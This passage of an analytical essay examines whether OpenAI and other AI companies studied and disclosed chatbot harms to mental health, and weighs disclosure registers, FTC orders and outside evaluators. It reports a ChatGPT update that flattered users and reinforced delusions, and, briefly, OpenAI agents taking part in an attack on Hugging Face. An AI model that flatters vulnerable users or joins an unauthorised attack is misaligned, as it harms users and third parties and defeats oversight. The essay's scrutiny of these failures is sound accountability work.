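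OpenAI replaced the update with the version from late March. Sam Altman, its chief executive, then acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. These included the version OpenAI had just restored. From that point the company knew that its default model flattered people. The public accounts do not show whether anyone then measured how much it flattered them, or how the flattery affected users who spent hours a day with the chatbot.

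### A psychiatrist and the first estimates

In July 2025 OpenAI said it had hired a full-time psychiatrist with a forensic background to help study ChatGPT's effects on mental health. Like a job posting, the hire showed only an intention, but the accompanying statement was more informative. Landymore, in *OpenAI Says It’s Hired a Forensic Psychiatrist*, quotes the company as saying, "We're developing ways to scientifically measure how ChatGPT's behavior might affect people emotionally." This suggests that the methods were unfinished in July, though the evidence is weak because a company that already had an unwelcome figure might have said the same. The statement is consistent with Hill and Valentino-DeVries's report that in the spring OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm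 or distress.

OpenAI published the first estimates on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people in the table are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, the figure in the Times investigation. Some people may be counted in more than one group because the groups overlap.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
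|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI cautions that these signs are so rare that small differences in method can change the figures considerably. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users as possibly psychotic or manic, that would be about 400,000 people, and only 160,000 of the 560,000 would be correct detections. The system will also have missed some people, so the true number could be higher or lower than the estimate. The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because people who already have psychosis use chatbots too.

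Outsiders know only roughly when OpenAI made this count. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and his team analysed a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 in August. If so, OpenAI held the results for less than three months, a reasonable time to check them and write them up. The dating test applied to IBM and Twitter doesn't help show that OpenAI knew the scale of the problem before outsiders complained, because the only known count came after months of news reports and emails from troubled users.

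OpenAI calls the count an "initial analysis", which suggests that it was the first, but it is unknown whether anyone there had made an earlier one. The March research had used classifiers to look for signs related to emotional attachment among voice users in late 2024. It used different definitions, so its results can't show whether attachment became more or less common over the following year.

### Adler's demand for proof

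Altman announced on 14 October, two weeks before OpenAI released its estimates, that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler replied in a New York Times essay that appeared after the estimates. Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* quotes his doubt about whether the issues "are actually fixed". Adler also objected that the estimates included no historical comparison, and he proposed regular public reports, perhaps every quarter.

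According to Fortune (2025), Adler had already read the complete chats of a user, Brooks, whose spiral into paranoia lasted about three weeks. A full transcript can show a lot about how a chatbot treated one person, but outsiders can't work out how common such episodes are from the chats that users choose to share. They depend on the company for the figures Adler wanted.

His objection is correct about users, because OpenAI published no earlier figure for the share of them showing signs of crisis. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does compare how its models responded. The 15 August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 27% of test conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania, and the 3 October version did so in 93%. The score for emotional reliance rose from 51% to 98%.

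These gains probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. If two equally safe models each mishandled 10% of conversations, but not the same ones, a test made up of the first model's failures would make the second look far safer. OpenAI says that the tests are deliberately difficult and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

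The company also estimated that, in ordinary use, responses that fell short of its standards became 65% less common in conversations about psychosis, mania or self-harm, and about 80% less common in conversations about emotional reliance. But the blog post gives only these reductions, not the rates before and after. A 65% fall could mean that bad responses dropped from 10% to 3.5% of these conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%. With 800 million users, that difference could affect many people.

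The addendum also shows that the tests for delusions and emotional reliance did not exist when OpenAI launched the August model. OpenAI ran them on that model later. Tests for self-harm did exist, so at launch the company had tested for some mental health dangers but not others.

### The break reminder

In their November investigation for the Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the safety researchers behind the March studies had suggested that ChatGPT nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. The researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and three employees said some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. By 27 October, OpenAI was listing break reminders among the measures it had added.

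Meta said it did not publish Project Mercury because the study's methods were weak. At OpenAI, the same kind of criticism came after publication and apparently delayed a change to the product. The delay is therefore not evidence that OpenAI suppressed a finding, although it may have mattered more to some users than the publication did.

The critics' doubts about the study were reasonable, because many people dropped out and it could show little about cause. But a reminder is easy to add and withdraw, so it needs less evidence than a medical treatment would. The company also released the April update on the strength of a small trial that measured mainly what users liked. The comparison is imperfect, because trying two versions on users is a sound way to learn which they prefer, but it suggests that the company accepted evidence of a product's popularity more readily than evidence that people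 were using it too much.

OpenAI had a commercial reason for this. The rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure by April 2025, and in October an internal memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A reminder to stop chatting doesn't obviously help with either. Still, none of the employees quoted says that anyone rejected the reminder for that reason, and the researchers' own hesitation may have been enough to stop it.

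### Tests of the newer models

Outsiders have since tested whether the models improved. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of AI models from several companies. Three older models, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. Recent models almost never encouraged or assisted suicide, though they would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide.

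Transluce used anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people talk to their chatbots about mental health to make its invented users more realistic. It depended on the companies for that data, but it released its transcripts, so other researchers can check the scoring. A bigger limitation is that it could test GPT-4o only through the interface for software developers, because OpenAI had retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The version most people used, in ChatGPT, may have behaved differently.

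OpenAI has released newer figures of its own. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The article also mentions a study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o.

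Together these results make it very likely that the models now respond better to people in crisis. They don't show how many fewer people come to harm, because simulated users can't recover or get worse. To find that out, someone would have to follow real users over time, or at least repeat the October 2025 count with the same definitions.

### Different answers for different parts

| Part of the risk | Classification | Evidence that would change it |
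|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, loneliness and dependence | Studied and published | An earlier or larger internal study with worse results |
| Flattery in the April 2025 update | Unstudied at release, although testers had noticed a problem | A test result from before 25 April, or a message refusing a test for fear of the answer |
| Share of users showing signs of crisis | Measured after August 2025 and published that October, with the date of the first measurement unknown | A count from before August 2025 |
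| Effect of the fixes | Better responses in company and outside tests, but effect on users unknown | Rates of bad responses in ordinary use, or repeated counts of users in crisis |

A test for flattery before the April release would show that the company had studied the risk, but if the result had been reassuring, the testers' unease would look like disagreement with the data. If the company made an early count of users in crisis, it might not have published it because the classifiers produced too many false alarms.

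No single verdict on OpenAI fits all of this evidence. The company published the March studies and the October estimates, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it hid the harm. But it also released the April update without a test for the problem its own staff had noticed, so saying that it studied the harm and was open about it would be incomplete. Calling OpenAI "fairly transparent" would not help a regulator, who needs to know that an order to publish might produce the missing rates of bad responses, while only a requirement to test would have helped with the April update.

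The March studies give outsiders little reason to trust OpenAI on questions they didn't cover. They concerned loneliness and dependence in adults, and included little on delusions and nothing on teenagers. The October estimates aren't broken down by age, though many young people ask chatbots for help. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, 13% of whom had consulted generative AI for mental health advice. Outsiders can't tell from these publications whether OpenAI never studied ChatGPT's effects on users under 18 or studied them and withheld the results.

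OpenAI may also have studied relationship advice. According to The Geek's *Люди всё чаще доверяют ChatGPT личную жизнь. В OpenAI заметили тревожную тенденцию*, a Russian summary of another New York Times report, internal OpenAI documents show that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations concern life advice, and almost half of those are about relationships. The company reportedly found that the chatbot's answers can reinforce a user's first emotional reaction instead of helping them step back. The summary gives no date, sample or method for this apparent finding, and no indication of whether OpenAI planned to publish it.

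## Records that would settle the question

A dated list of every study OpenAI began would show whether it has ever studied ChatGPT's effects on users under 18, provided someone could check that the list was complete. If the list included such a study that OpenAI never published, outsiders would need drafts, review comments and messages to find out why.

### Different records for the two questions

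| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Complete list of studies begun | Whether the company studied the risk, and when |
| Protocol and dataset | What the study could have detected, and whether anyone finished it |
| Successive drafts of a paper | Whether the conclusion changed, and after whose comments |
| Reviewers' comments and the final decision | The reason people gave at the time |
| Proposals that managers turned down | Whether somebody avoided a study |

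An entry on the list proves that a study exists, but a missing entry is evidence that no study exists only if the list is complete. Auditors can look for gaps by comparing the list with records that staff create for other purposes. Project Mercury, for example, involved a survey firm, which would normally send invoices. A test that one engineer runs on an AI model produces no invoice, but it uses computing time, which the company may log.

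Messages from the time of the decision are better evidence of motive than the explanation a company gives in court years later. But people write carefully when they expect lawyers to read their messages, and a manager can reject a proposed study by phone without leaving a written record.

The company's decisions about other papers may be more revealing. Someone who could see all of these decisions could check whether the company would have released the same study with a favourable result. Suppose the tutoring company's reviewers rejected the unfavourable trial because a third of the schools had dropped out. If they approved a favourable trial that lost as many schools, the dropouts were probably not the real reason for the rejection.

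### A complete file on antidepressants

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. The FDA's reviews therefore cover trials that no journal published. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) used those reviews to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

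| FDA's view of the result | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 (51%) positive. The drugs' benefit looked about a third larger in the published reports than in the FDA's data.

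Outsiders studying AI companies don't know how many studies there were to publish, a number the FDA's file supplied for its trials. With that number, they could calculate what a lack of publication implies. Companies and journals left 61% of the unfavourable trials in the FDA's file unpublished, compared with 3% of the favourable ones. Unfavourable trials were therefore about 23 times as likely to go unpublished, and they made up 22 of the 23 unpublished trials (96%).

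The file also gives a rough idea of how often trials stay unpublished for reasons unrelated to their results. If unfavourable trials had gone missing at the same rate as favourable ones, about one would be missing instead of 22. The result therefore seems to have mattered for most of the 22. But the rate for favourable trials is very uncertain because it is based on a single missing trial, and the unfavourable trials may also have had more flaws.

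Even so, Turner and colleagues could not determine who was responsible for the missing papers. Researchers and drug companies may not have submitted them, journals may have rejected them, or both. Only a drug company's decision not to submit a paper could count as suppression by the company. The FDA's file showed that all 74 trials existed, but it did not show why any trial went unpublished.

The unpublished share also varies widely around the average from drug to drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* gives it as zero for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 67% for bupropion. Each drug had only about six trials on average, so one or two missing trials can change its percentage considerably.

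Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47% of the unfavourable trials in line with the FDA's view, up from 11% for the older drugs (the later paper counts the older trials slightly differently). By then, new rules required companies to register trials, starting in 2005, and to report results, under a 2007 law. These rules may well have helped, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of other changes.

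The trials of vilazodone, a newer drug, show how an incomplete register can mislead. Its two favourable trials have numbers in a public registry, and journals published both. No journal published its five unfavourable trials, and the paper's list gives no registry numbers for them, perhaps because they are older than the registration rule. Someone who searched only the public registry and the journals would have concluded that the drug had never failed a trial.

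A regulator that holds a complete record can also release only part of it. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports a request to the FDA for everything the agency could release on six antidepressants. The released files omitted the average improvement in nine trials that had failed to find a significant benefit. The researchers found data for four of the nine on a drug company's website.

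### A register for AI studies

No American regulator has to approve a chatbot before its release, so AI companies don't have the same reason as drug companies to hand over every study. A law could require AI companies to keep a register, but it couldn't simply copy the rules for medicine.

A drug trial takes years and follows a written plan, but an AI researcher may try 200 versions of a test in an afternoon. If each version has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten will look alarming by chance. Registering every version would make the important results hard to find, but registering only the interesting ones would hide the failures again. A sensible compromise would be to register one entry for each question a researcher investigates, including the number of attempts, and have the company keep the logs.

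The rule would also have to specify which work needs an entry. It could cover any study that involves human participants or real users' conversations, and any test whose results go to the people deciding on a release. OpenAI's trial with MIT and its October 2025 count of users in crisis would both have qualified. Gretchen Krueger's early tests with questions about eating disorders might not have, so a register could still miss the first warnings.

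Each entry should record whether the researchers finished the study and, if not, who stopped it and why. It should also include the original plan, with any result that would justify stopping early. If Meta had filed such a plan before the Mercury pilot, people would have less to argue about now.

Some studies are dangerous to describe in public, and occasionally even a title could help someone planning an attack. A regulator could hold the full register and publish only the number of finished and unpublished studies in each area, for instance three finished studies of biological misuse, two of them unpublished. Outsiders could then press for the conclusions of those two studies without learning their methods.

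A company could also prove the date of a result without revealing the result, by depositing a digital fingerprint. This is a short code calculated from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone edits the file. Twitter could have used one to show that its first analysis of photo cropping had the results the company later claimed. Fingerprints would not reveal a study that the company left out.

### What regulators can already obtain

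Governments have some powers to demand information, but not all of those powers cover unpublished studies, and the public sees only part of what companies hand over.

| Power | Does it reach unpublished studies? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders, September 2025 | Yes, on possible harm from companion chatbots | A planned report, with confidential details combined or anonymised |
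| FTC demands, October 2026 | Probably, if they concern safety incidents or safeguards | No documents so far |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly summaries, and only on catastrophic risks | Reports that the companies publish |
| European Union's AI Act | Yes, if the European Commission needs them to check compliance | Little, because officials must protect trade secrets |

The FTC protects consumers and can study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law. In September 2025 it announced that it had used this power to order Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure and monitor the harm their chatbots may do, particularly to children and teenagers.

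The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* cites media reports that some companies had not adequately evaluated the risks to children. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak also mentioned reports that employees might have warned their companies. These reports correspond to two different explanations for a company's silence: it may never have studied the risk, or it may have studied it and withheld the result.

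The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires something close to the list of studies that outsiders lack. Each company must describe all its research on a possible link between its chatbot and any harm, whatever the date. For each study, it must give the title, the people responsible, the start and end dates, the methods and the findings. The FTC's definition of research includes questionnaires and experiments on users, so a company should not be able to omit a study just by calling it "product analysis".

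Companies must also state the number and ages of the people studied, so OpenAI's answer should show whether it has studied users under 18. A company official has to swear to the answers. A sworn statement that no such research exists would be much better evidence that the company never studied the risk than a gap in its publications would be.

The order is less useful for finding out why a company did not publish a study. The FTC did not ask whether the companies had published each study or, if not, why. For the studies themselves, the companies need only produce documents "sufficient to show" the answers to the FTC's questions, which may leave out messages about a rejected paper. But they must hand over all documents about concerns that employees raised over harm, including drafts and chat messages. Those could include a researcher's complaint that managers had blocked her paper.

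The FTC also asked why companies rejected measures that might reduce harm, such as time limits. OpenAI's answer could explain why the company went months without acting on its researchers' suggestion of a break reminder.

The FTC has said it will report confidential commercial information only in combined or anonymous form. If it reported that three of the seven companies had studied their chatbots' effects on teenagers, outsiders would gain a base rate but wouldn't know which three. In June 2026, nine months after the orders, MLex (2026) described the report as forthcoming. An earlier FTC study of investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies did end in a public staff report, which FTC (2025) announced in January 2025.

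The FTC has since begun an investigation that could lead to enforcement. In October 2026 it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and also covered marketing materials. Investigators could therefore compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew, a comparison that was very informative about ExxonMobil.

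On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Investigators can ask an executive directly why a study stopped, though she will have had time to prepare her answer with lawyers. An investigation is not an accusation, and by 4 November the FTC had announced no action against OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI said it would cooperate constructively, while Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

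SB 53 mainly requires large AI developers in California to write new reports, not hand over old studies. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each major new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition would not cover a trial showing that pupils learn less.

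### Employees who report

*What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up*, a collection of cases by the whistleblower support organisation AIWI, calls SB 53 the first American state law with whistleblower protections for AI. The law protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a responsible person in the company. Such a report could bring an unpublished study to a regulator's attention, but the public might never hear of it.

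The protection does not cover talking to journalists, which is how outsiders learn of many internal disputes. Of the 22 cases AIWI collected, 16 became public when anonymous insiders spoke to the press.

AIWI did not contact the companies, and some of its summaries overstate the evidence. For example, it says OpenAI "suppressed" research on AI's economic harm, although nobody has publicly identified a finished study that the company withheld.

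One case AIWI names is that of Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the *Gender Shades* study and later worked at Google. AIWI says her manager had approved a paper on the risks of AI before executives blocked it. Google said at the time that the paper did not meet its publication standards. The paper's existence was never in doubt, but to judge Google's explanation, an outsider would need the reviewers' comments on this paper and on others that Google approved.

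### Outside evaluators

Companies can also voluntarily let outsiders examine their records. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine internal records about the attack. The two organisations published their report in August 2026. METR said that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part, which outsiders could not have worked out from the damage alone.

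The review was narrow, however. It covered a single incident that was already public, and its authors called it "brief", according to KJZZ. It was not designed to list OpenAI's unpublished studies. The reviewers also depended on OpenAI for access, and the company later dismissed their main technical contact.

On 12 September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. The dismissed researchers feared that the company would back out, and Mikita Balesni worried that it would cut its ties with METR. OpenAI said it was still committed, and its October pilot with METR and Redwood supports that, although redactions prevent outsiders from seeing everything the evaluators learned.

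Evaluators could report whether a company had studied a risk without publishing anything sensitive. For example, they might state that they had read all four of the unpublished studies the company had completed on that risk, and that one contradicted its public claims. Such a statement would be of little use unless the evaluators had access to the full list of studies and the right to say publicly when the company refused a request.

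Infobae reports that METR is part of the FTC's investigation. The FTC may be able to compare what a company tells it with what the company showed METR. A company that expects this comparison may be more reluctant to let evaluators in, or its lawyers may want to restrict what the evaluators keep.

Researchers who can't see the files can still send every company the same questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 for openness. For the previous edition, companies had to report on themselves, and on average they revealed new information on 16.6 of the 100 points. The average score then fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and new companies may explain part of the fall, but Meta's score dropped by 29 points.

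Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose that they have tested for risks but give limited detail about their methods. A future edition of their study could ask each company how many studies of harm it began in the past year and how many it published. Some companies would refuse to answer, but outsiders would at least know what they had declined to disclose.

### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

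If companies have to publish every bad result, they may decide not to look for risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models this problem. In the model, consumers benefit when a firm must disclose what it already knows. But firms investigate more risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results, so voluntary disclosure can leave society better off overall.

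In the earlier disclosure model, when half of all companies have studied the risk, outsiders give a silent company a score of 0.41 out of 1. A company that runs a trial can publish a result above 0.41 and withhold a worse one. Its average score is then 0.59, a gain of 0.17 before the cost of the trial. If it must publish whatever it finds, its average score is 0.5. Outsiders also give a silent company 0.5, because they know it isn't hiding anything. The trial then gains the company nothing on average, and it still has to pay the researchers.

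This assumes that companies run trials only to impress outsiders, but the tutoring company might want to know whether its product works so that it can improve it. Polinsky and Shavell also find that if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because a firm pays whether or not it reveals the risk. AI companies seldom face such complete liability, so the objection deserves serious attention.

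One reply is to require testing as well as disclosure, as the FDA does. A drug company can't avoid an unwelcome result by running no trials, because it needs evidence that a drug works before selling it. The four newer antidepressants had 7.5 trials each on average, compared with about six for the older ones, and their median trial had three times as many participants. This suggests that regulators can ask for more openness without losing the trials they require, though disclosure rules could still affect companies that are free to choose whether to test.

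A duty to test would cover only risks that regulators had thought of. For other risks, a register could list proposals that managers turned down as well as studies that began, so that an avoided study would leave some record. Managers might then discourage staff from writing proposals, so employees would still need protection.

Companies could also comply by running a weak test. Suppose the tutoring company has to check whether pupils learn less, and it chooses a trial so small that it has only a 20% chance of detecting real harm. Even if the harm were real, the company could truthfully report no significant effect four times out of five. A regulator would therefore have to set a minimum size for the trial or let an outside evaluator design it.
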